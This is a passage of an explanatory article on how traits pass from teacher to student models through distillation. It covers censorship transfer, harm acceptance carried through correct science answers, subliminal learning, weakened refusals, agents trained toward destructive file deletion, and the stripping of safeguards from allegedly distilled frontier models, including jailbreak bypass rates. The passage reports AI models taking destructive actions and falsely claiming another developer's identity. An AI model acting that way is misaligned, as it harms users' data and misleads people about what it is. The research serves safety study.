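For example, DeepSeek blamed the famine of the Great Leap Forward on bad weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll. The judges scored this answer 35, 30, 40 and 8, an average of 28.25. Its answer on the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, named Stalin and forced collectivization and averaged 81.5, a gap of 53.25. A human reviewer scored the two answers 20 and 75, a similar gap of 55. Comparing paired answers can distinguish a model that avoids China's difficult subjects from one that avoids difficult subjects in general, which Conmy's measure can't do.

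The table shows the results for the 76 political pairs. The middle columns give $100-F$, so higher numbers mean more censorship.

| Model | China questions | Control questions | Gap | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 73 |

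The researchers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so a filter in an online service can't explain its gap. The student distilled from DeepSeek was slightly less censored after training than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 over all 152 pairs, which implies a gap of about 19 points on the economic pairs alone. The three versions of GPT-OSS had gaps of 2.6 to 3.9 overall and almost none on the political pairs, so their gaps on the economic pairs must have averaged around 7. Even the untrained model had a gap on the economic pairs, probably because the Chinese events are less well documented than the controls.

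### Why the two results differ

The small number of questions can't explain the disagreement. If GPT-OSS had moved four fifths of the way toward its teacher, as Conmy's Llama student did, its gap on the political pairs would have been about 36 points, which is large enough to detect. A shift of a few points could have gone unnoticed. When the researchers trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on its own corrections, with no Chinese teacher involved, its gap moved from +3.74 to −3.16. That comparison had only 33 to 36 usable pairs, so it was noisier than the one for the larger model.

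The setups differ in nearly everything else.

| | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B, a base model | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished assistant |
| Prompts | 20,000 on many subjects | 220, all on finance |
| What the student learned from | The teacher's full answers | Corrections at the point of an error |
| Measure | Facts denied, 90 questions | Gap between matched questions, 152 pairs |

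CTGT's training method probably matters most. By cgorlla's account, the student first attempts a finance problem, and the researchers insert a hint where its reasoning goes wrong. They then train it on roughly the next 100 tokens, using the reverse KL divergence. According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an analysis of the study by the security company Penligent, DeepSeek wrote only the hints and the student wrote the continuation. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla refer in their introduction to "DeepSeek's continuations", which would give the teacher a larger role. Either way, the student trained on little text. The data included 181 completions for supervised training and 176 on-policy examples, which at 100 tokens each come to under 18,000 tokens per pass. By comparison, Gemma's answers in Conmy's distress experiment ran to 18 million tokens.

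The finance scores also suggest that DeepSeek had little influence on the student. A version of GPT-OSS that wrote its own hints did as well on financial reasoning as the version trained with DeepSeek's help. If DeepSeek's help gave the student no extra benefit even in finance, the subject of the training, there is no particular reason to expect that the student adopted DeepSeek's political censorship.

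Readers on Hacker News made a simpler objection, that finance data obviously can't transmit censorship because it contains nothing about China. cgorlla replied that the test was meant to find out whether a student picks up a teacher's unrelated behavior along with a skill. Conmy's result supports this reply, since his data also contained almost nothing about China and the Llama student still began denying facts. But his prompts covered many subjects, including some politics if the follow-up work is right, while a teacher's answers about option pricing are unlikely to include views on governments.

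The choice of student may matter too. A base model has to learn from the teacher's answers how an assistant behaves, whereas GPT-OSS already had its own way of handling political questions. Being a finished assistant can't fully protect a student, because Nemotron was one too and still picked up blackmail. A clearer test would train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's full answers to Conmy's 20,000 prompts. CTGT plans instead to try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen. The result may be hard to interpret, because Conmy found that Qwen's base model already censors.

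The study therefore suggests only that a company can probably use a Chinese model for small corrections in a technical subject without importing its censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presented the findings more broadly, as undercutting one of the US government's main concerns about Chinese open models. But it noted that the study covered a single pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship didn't transfer.

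*R1dacted* (2025) compares censorship in R1 with that in V3 and the distilled models, including DeepSeek's own Llama-based students of R1. It also tests how different ways of adding censored examples affect what a student learns. Censorship in the R1 students would be less surprising than in Conmy's students, because the R1 students' training data included factual questions, some of which could easily have concerned China.

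### Looking for what carries the trait

Conmy does not know how distress or censorship gets through the filters. One possible explanation is "phantom transfer", in which a hidden trait passes through filtered data even between different base models. He is not sure the published examples are genuine, because a filter can miss associated ideas. For example, a filter that removes mentions of London might leave in remarks about rain or fish and chips.

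Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), studied the problem with the phantom-transfer datasets, which come in pairs, one from a clean teacher and one from a teacher with a planted trait, so the researchers know what there is to find. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait without a description of what to look for, as a developer would need to do if they suspected a teacher of passing something on.

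In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) compared two teachers, keeping everything else the same. One was the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, and the other was a version trained to prefer gambles, which sometimes made up excuses for its choices. Each teacher answered three sets of prompts: dilemmas that allowed either a gamble or a guaranteed option, dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option, and everyday tasks mixed with 10% of the rule-bound dilemmas. Koghuashvili then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each of the six resulting datasets.

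Students of the altered teacher learned to rationalize breaking the rule, and this could happen even when their training data contained no rule to break. The effect also appeared in Gemma 4 12B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so it doesn't require a student from the teacher's family. The training data was closer to the trait than Conmy's, because hundreds of arguments for gambling already demonstrate most of the behavior. But a filter for broken rules would have removed nothing from the data with no rule to break, since either choice was allowed.

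## Acceptance of harm passed on through correct answers to science questions

Tang and Yen trained their student models only on correct answers to science and reasoning questions, whereas Koghuashvili's students trained on arguments for gambling. Tang and Yen's students still differed in how readily they accepted harm to people, depending on which version of the teacher had written the answers. The researchers call this effect "imprinting".

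### How ManagerBench measures harm avoidance

The measure comes from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a collection of invented management decisions. In each one, the model has a goal, such as raising a farm's yield, and chooses between an option that reaches the goal but carries a stated risk to people, such as a 5% chance of minor injuries, and a safe option that misses the goal. The scenarios add pressure, such as the information that competitors already take the risk. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option.

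A model could score 100% on harm avoidance by avoiding every kind of loss, so Simhi and colleagues added control scenarios in which only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture would be damaged. Control pragmatism is the share of these scenarios in which the model pursues the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.9% on harm avoidance but only 12.9% on control pragmatism, while GPT-4o scored 44.1% and 97.3%. When asked directly, the models judged harm much as people did, so a low harm avoidance score mostly reflects a model's priorities rather than a failure to notice the harm.

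### Two teachers made from one model

Tang and Yen trained teacher models on 22 unfinished first-person statements, each with two possible endings. One begins, "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the cautious ending, the speaker holds the change until the risk is gone. In the other, the speaker considers two percent low enough to proceed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B toward the cautious endings and another toward the opposite ones. During training, they also pushed each model's internal activity toward the ending it was not being trained to choose, so that the learned preference had to withstand interference. They made a second pair of teachers from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

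The researchers also trained a copy of each model on neutral statements, such as whether to record a distance in metres or feet. They needed this control because, in a pilot study where models learned to agree or disagree with statements, training on statements unrelated to safety or personality produced 68% of the shift toward harm that the researchers were trying to create. The format of the training text can therefore change ManagerBench scores by itself. In the final design, the neutral copies did not differ significantly from the original models in harm avoidance.

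The harm-accepting Qwen teacher chose the safe option in 24.9% of scenarios, the original model in 50.6%, and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 21.2%, 36.8% and 48.0%. Scores for knowledge, instruction-following and refusals did not change significantly.

The teachers then answered the same questions, of which the researchers kept the 6,943 that every Qwen version got right. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, all finished assistants with different base models from their teachers. (Qwen2.5-7B does share a developer and nearly all its vocabulary with Qwen3-32B.)

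### What the students took over

The table gives each student's harm avoidance before training and after training on answers from the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. The gap is the difference between the last two.

| Teachers | Student | Before (%) | Original (%) | Harm-accepting (%) | Harm-avoiding (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
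| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The two Qwen teachers were 31.4 points apart. In the table, the gap between the Qwen2.5 students is about 88% of that difference, and the gap between the Granite students is about 75%. Two more training runs gave smaller gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. In every run, the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoided harm more than the other teacher's student did.

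A developer who only tested the students before and after training would have missed the effect. With the Qwen teachers, no student of the harm-accepting teacher became significantly more accepting of harm, and Ministral became significantly less accepting. The original teacher's answers raised harm avoidance in all three students, but the harm-accepting teacher's answers produced little or none of that improvement.

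Imprinting was much weaker with the Mistral teachers, although they differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen pair. Ministral, which comes from the same company as these teachers, showed a gap of only 6 points, so a shared developer isn't enough for strong transfer. Tang and Yen did not find the cause.

Some of the added harm avoidance was general caution. After learning from the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher, Granite also gave up its goals more often to protect objects, which lowered its control pragmatism from 94.7% to 81.7%.

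Refusals followed no consistent pattern. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5 complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 20.5% to 22.0% after fine-tuning on answers from any of the three Qwen teachers. It looks more like fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals than like the model inherited the change from its teacher. A model's willingness to accept harm in its decisions can therefore change separately from its refusals. But the experiment can't show whether refusals are harder to inherit, because the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers refused at almost the same rate.

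### Divergence tokens

To find out what in the answers carried the difference, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answer and compared the word each would most likely write next. Let $p_W$ be the probabilities of the teacher that wrote the answer and $p_O$ those of the other teacher. Position $n$ is a divergence token if

$$\arg\max_v p_W(v\mid x,y_{<n})=y_n \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_v p_O(v\mid x,y_{<n})\neq y_n$$

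About 2% of positions qualified. The researchers left these positions, the set $D$, out of the training loss:

$$L=-\sum_{n\notin D}\log p_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})$$

The words stayed in the text as context, but the student was no longer trained to produce them. As a control, other students were trained with an equal number of random positions left out of the training targets.

| Student | Gap with all positions (points) | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
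|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Accuracy on held-out questions barely changed. Granite's result is good evidence that these few positions account for much of the effect. Qwen2.5's result is weaker evidence, because retraining it with no positions left out gave a gap as small as 18.7. Schrodi and colleagues, who introduced divergence tokens, found that leaving them out largely stopped transfer through number sequences. In ordinary prose, more of the signal seems to be in other tokens. The definition of divergence tokens also misses places where the teachers prefer the same word but with different probabilities, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

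The tokens themselves look harmless. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Other distinctive words were "spread" and "round" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. Each of the six words also occurs in the endings its teacher was trained on, such as one about rounding a risk down. The teachers seem to have carried some vocabulary from those 22 statements into their science answers. It isn't obvious why such words would make a student with a different base model more or less careful about people.

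### Rewritten answers and scores without text

If the signal lies in word choice, paraphrasing the answers might remove it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. The harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more cautious in all nine pairings of rewriter and student, though the gap varied. For the Granite student, it was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers and 7.3 when Granite did.

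The rewriter also had an effect. Answers rewritten by Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three, lowered Qwen2.5's harm avoidance by 10 to 27 points, whichever teacher wrote the originals.

The rewriting may have been too light to be a strong test, since Qwen2.5 kept over 90% of the words from divergence positions when it did the rewriting. The rewriting instruction came from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which found that faithful paraphrases could pass a preference from one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to another, though only two of five traits passed strongly.

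In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's scores and never trains on the teacher's text. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance was 28.4% with scores from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with scores from the harm-avoiding one. Granite's was 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from training on text, but Tang and Yen tried only one setting and didn't tune it. Granite took on its teacher's disposition even though it became less accurate on held-out questions in every run.

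Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a stronger effect when teacher and student started from the same model. Their teachers had learned to give harmful responses on one narrow subject. Students picked up more of this misalignment through on-policy distillation than through SFT, even though the prompts were harmless. When the researchers kept the teacher fixed and changed the prompts or texts, they found that the data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined which tasks were most affected.

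On-policy distillation does not pass on every trait equally fast. In *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the teachers ended a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error their students almost never made. After 42 training updates, the reverse KL had raised the students' error rate by less than 0.05 points, and the forward KL had raised it by 13 to 23. Suppose the student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. Apart from the learning rate, the push on the student's log-odds of making the error is roughly

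$$\text{reverse: } 2p(1-p)\left(\ln\tfrac{q}{1-q}-\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right),\qquad \text{forward: } 2(q-p)$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the size of the gradient is 0.008 under the reverse KL and 0.4 under the forward KL. If the student already makes the error 10% of the time, the sizes are 0.15 and 0.2. The reverse KL is therefore slow to introduce an error the student rarely makes, though some students picked it up with longer training. This may help explain the on-policy imprinting, because any student already writes words like "how" and "hold" and needs only a small change to use them differently.

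### Repair after distillation

Tang and Yen tried three kinds of safety training on students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen teachers. One was SFT on 5,000 safe responses from an existing dataset. The other two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. Generic DPO used pairs from the same safety dataset, and targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs written in the style of ManagerBench. The table shows harm avoidance.

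| Student | Teacher | No repair (%) | SFT (%) | Generic DPO (%) | Targeted DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Both kinds of DPO helped every student but left a difference between the two teachers' students. Whether that difference matters depends on what the developer wants. After generic DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was far more cautious than the unrepaired student of the original teacher. But its control pragmatism also fell from 92.7% to 75.4%, so it became more cautious about objects as well.

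After SFT, all the students complied with at least 60% of HarmBench requests, up from 21% or less, and lost accuracy on held-out questions. They also pursued the goal in over 99% of the control scenarios, so garbled answers didn't cause their low harm avoidance. These results don't show that safety SFT fails in general. This run used a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO's, and SFT on other safety data has worked well, as in the refusal-training experiments.

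Changing the data before distillation also worked. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4% in Qwen2.5 and from 28.1% to 38.2% in Granite.

Someone repairing a downloaded student may not have its original training data. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) train the model on preferred and rejected responses, and use other text in place of the missing data to limit changes to its other predictions. On small distilled GPT-2 models, this improved their measure of ethical judgment by 5% to 9% and their measure of truthfulness by 2% to 5%. The method has not yet been shown to work on models as capable as these students.

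### Subliminal learning and related cases

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write only number sequences. A copy of the same model trained on those numbers chose owls more often as its favorite animal. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that the effect occurs only if teacher and student have the same base model or base models that behave alike. The researchers also proved that when a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher.

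Imprinting crosses between different base models, so that proof doesn't cover it. The training text is also ordinary prose, whose word choices can carry meaning for any language model. The mechanisms of imprinting and subliminal learning may still overlap. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the student's internal activity, even when the training text is paraphrased prose. Tang and Yen moved the parameters of the harm-avoiding teacher's student step by step toward those of the harm-accepting teacher's student, and the altered student chose harm increasingly often. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect.

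Refusals can pass through harmless answers too, at least between copies of one model. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by pushing its internal activity away from the direction associated with refusing. They trained students on its answers to harmless prompts and compared them with students of the unaltered teacher. If $A$ is the attack success rate, the share of the teacher's change that reached the student is

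$$\tau=\frac{A_{\text{student of weakened}}-A_{\text{student of unaltered}}}{A_{\text{weakened teacher}}-A_{\text{unaltered teacher}}}$$

Without the weakening, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 4% of harmful requests and its student with 6%. At the strongest setting, these rates rose to 92% and 60%, so $\tau$ was 0.61. For Llama-2, $\tau$ was 0.32, but 19% of the teacher's outputs had become incoherent. This experiment is close to the comparison missing from the research on R1's students, because only the teacher's willingness to refuse changed. It doesn't show that the same would happen between different base models.

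In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B agent to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it plan routine tasks that required no deletion. They discarded every plan containing words such as "delete", "purge" or "clean" and trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Llama without this training.

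Part of that rise came from the short plans, which taught the student to act without investigating first, rather than from the teacher's preference for deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks still reached 16.4%. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate and their actions took effect, the deletion teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions.

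The results varied widely, from 8.8% to 59.8% over three runs of the first test. The evidence for transfer to another model family is weak, since one of three Qwen students chose destructive actions less often than before training. The filter may even have helped pass on the trait through its selection of tasks, since it removed 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. However, larger models also inherited the trait when the filter kept most of the data, so the effect doesn't require heavy filtering.

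### Teachers built to differ

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the teachers the traits they then looked for in the students. Tang and Yen's 22 statements deal with small risks of injury, harm that is hard to trace and common industry practice. These are also themes in ManagerBench, so the two teachers differed on exactly what the test measures. Milder differences may not pass on at all. When Konig and colleagues made Llama-2 comply with 45% of harmful requests, its student complied with only 5%.

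Ordinary models differ in how often they avoid harm, and Tang and Yen's results allow a rough check of whether students inherit those differences. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm 13.7 points more often than the original Mistral-Small. Students of Qwen3-32B also avoided harm more often than students of Mistral-Small, by 18.9 points when the student was Qwen2.5 and by 13.7 points when it was Ministral or Granite. This is what we would expect if students inherit such differences, and nobody had built this one into the teachers.

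Still, these two teachers also differ in how they write, and the pilot study showed that the format of training text can shift ManagerBench scores. Having one model rewrite both teachers' answers would reduce that problem but add the rewriter's own influence.

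## Unauthorized copies of frontier models and their safeguards

Tang and Yen built both their teachers and their students, so they knew exactly which text the students had received from the teachers. For some commercial models, the teacher is only alleged. In 2026, American AI companies and US security agencies accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling frontier models, the most capable ones available, and Anthropic argued that the copies lose the original models' safeguards. The accusers have published a good deal about how the data was collected, but much less is public about how the finished models behave, and almost nothing about whether distillation caused that behavior.

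### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs.

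By September 2026, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation. Anthropic notes in the report that OpenAI has been drawing attention to the practice since early 2025.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million | May to July |
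| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |
| SenseTime | | no count given | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but many of these did not produce answers for a student model to copy. In one ten-day period, for example, Zhipu used most of its traffic to have Claude clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected.

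The US NSA, CISA and FBI also issued a joint cybersecurity advisory in the same month (2026). They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the companies pursue it "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory's summary covers how the companies get the data and what this means for American technological leadership, but not how safely the resulting models behave. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the US tries to constrain Chinese models.

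Anthropic's wording on safeguards has changed. In February it made a prediction, and in September it stated flatly that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to an unauthorized student. In October it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models have in practice "been released without proportionally robust safeguards". (It also estimated that new defenses had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%.) The October claim is the easiest to defend, because it concerns what developers chose to release and doesn't depend on whether distillation removed any safeguards.

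### From collected data to a finished model

The evidence that these companies collected data looks fairly strong, although only Anthropic can see the underlying records. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

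Which data went into which model is less certain. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was available before August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic describes the campaigns it detected as aimed at its Opus models. This makes it hard to choose which teacher to compare K3 with.

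Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a rubric, so that the scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If a DeepSeek model later avoids those subjects, it has learned to do so from text that Claude wrote, but DeepSeek chose that behavior.

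Two commentators doubt that distillation explains as much as the accusations imply. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the core question is how much distillation improves performance. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models further.

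### How safe the alleged copies are

The most detailed test is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model and ran them on its own servers, so no filter in an online service could affect the results.

The researchers first sent 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when the researchers disguised them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it refused none of them. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models tested.

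GLM-5.2 therefore refuses when a user states a harmful purpose, but it helps when the same kind of work looks like ordinary security research, which defenders also need.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested its successor, GLM-5.3, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

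Zhipu, by contrast, said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen these controls. Both accounts could be accurate, because a developer can train a model to refuse but do the training poorly.

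Kimi K3 was no more restrictive about hacking than GLM-5.2. When the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models.

These comparisons are reasonable for judging risk but a poor test of inheritance. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with all their usual protections, including separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. A student model can't inherit a classifier by copying another model's answers. Similarly, R1's downloadable weights don't include the filter on DeepSeek's website. Any company that releases open weights gives up that layer of protection, whether or not it used distillation. CAISI also points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Anzen Research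 warns that some refusal figures in its audit of Kimi K3 measure the provider's behavior as well as the model's.

A fairer test would compare the models' own refusals. CAISI has already measured the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external protections switched off, and it could run its refusal tests on the same versions.

In DeepSeek's own test, R1 without its filter refused slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its alleged teachers, but gave unsafe answers more than twice as often. (The original R1 can't have learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later.) Claude was safer mainly because of what it wrote when it did answer. Judging what is safe to include in an answer is probably harder to copy than refusing, as the experiments with o1-mini's answers suggested.

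### Why their refusals might be weak

One possible cause is that the collected data contained few refusals, so the students were trained mostly on examples of the teacher complying. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which rarely call for refusal. Laboratories can also pick teachers that refuse less often. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu employees judged their safeguards to be weaker.

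Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation helped a student gain dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it doesn't describe the experiments. If the result is right, it is the best argument for Anthropic's position, because skill would spread to subjects the data barely covers while refusals would not.

But caution can spread that way too. In Tang and Yen's experiments, training on an ordinary Qwen3 model's science answers made all three students more averse to harm, though one of them also complied with more harmful requests. The claim that safeguards do not transfer is therefore too broad, though it may well hold for refusals.

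A teacher's safeguards might also limit what a student can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at cyber exploits. This could happen if the teacher's safeguards blocked the most useful demonstrations. K3 scored 32% on the Chrome exploit tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. The gap could have many other causes, including a difference in general ability.

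A second cause is that the developer put little effort into safety training, or trained the model for the wrong situations. GLM-5.2's record fits this explanation well, since the model handles openly malicious questions but not agentic tasks. Most of the Chinese developers face the same accusation, yet their models differ in how they answer biology questions, which also suggests that developers' decisions matter.

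Later training may also have eroded the model's refusals. Yong and Bach found that training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code can do this. According to Axios, Zhipu had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Rewarding a model for completing such tasks could plausibly make it less likely to refuse them, even without a teacher model.

Outsiders with only the final weights can't separate these causes. The developer could do so by testing copies of the model saved before training on the collected data, just after it, and after reinforcement learning. The developer would also need a control version trained on the same prompts with answers from a different source. Researchers can't cleanly separate the causes of refusals even in the R1 students, whose teacher and training data are much better documented.

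### Models that claim to be Claude or ChatGPT

When a model identifies itself as another company's, people often take this as proof of copying. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often 16 models do this. They wrote 12 prompts that ask about identity indirectly. One asks how a museum exhibit about the model would name its developer, and another asks which organization a film detective would accuse of making it. Each prompt started ten conversations, with up to three follow-up questions if the model was evasive. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results.

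MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, Step-3.5-Flash in 66% and Kimi K2.5 in 61%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. The models that named the wrong company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational. They also checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found the judge inconsistent in classifying false claims as direct or hedged.

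Sunbowen Lee and colleagues took a similar approach earlier in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). They used a jailbreaking tool to get past models' trained identities, and also measured how closely the models' responses resembled those of other models. According to Krishna and Jain, the study concluded that many widely used models show high degrees of distillation.

The trouble is that a model can learn another model's name without anyone distilling it. The web is full of chatbot conversations, and these can end up in pretraining data by accident, as DeepSeek says happened with V3-Base. How much a false name proves depends on how often models that were not distilled also give one. If $D$ means that the developer distilled the named model and $C$ that the student claims its name, then

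$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(\text{not }D\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(C\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose distilled models claim the name in 60% of conversations and other models do so in 2%. If the chance that a model was distilled starts at 50%, one such claim raises it to about 97%. If other models claim the name 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 60%. Krishna and Jain didn't test models with known training histories, so their study doesn't give the rate for models that weren't distilled. Llama's near-zero score isn't a good substitute, because the model dates from 2024 and its training text predates much of the chatbot writing now online.

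A low rate of false identity claims doesn't rule out distillation either. Between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, direct false claims fell from 74% to 14%, yet Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into both generations. Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6. The developers probably taught the newer models their own names, which is easy to do. In Conmy's experiment, removing identity text stopped a student model from calling itself Gemma but left its distress unchanged.

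Answers attributed to another model may sometimes come from Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar with requests from certain coding tools. Krishna and Jain accessed the models they tested through an online service, so they couldn't be sure which model was replying. Repeating the test with downloaded weights, which CAISI used for GLM-5.2, would avoid this problem.
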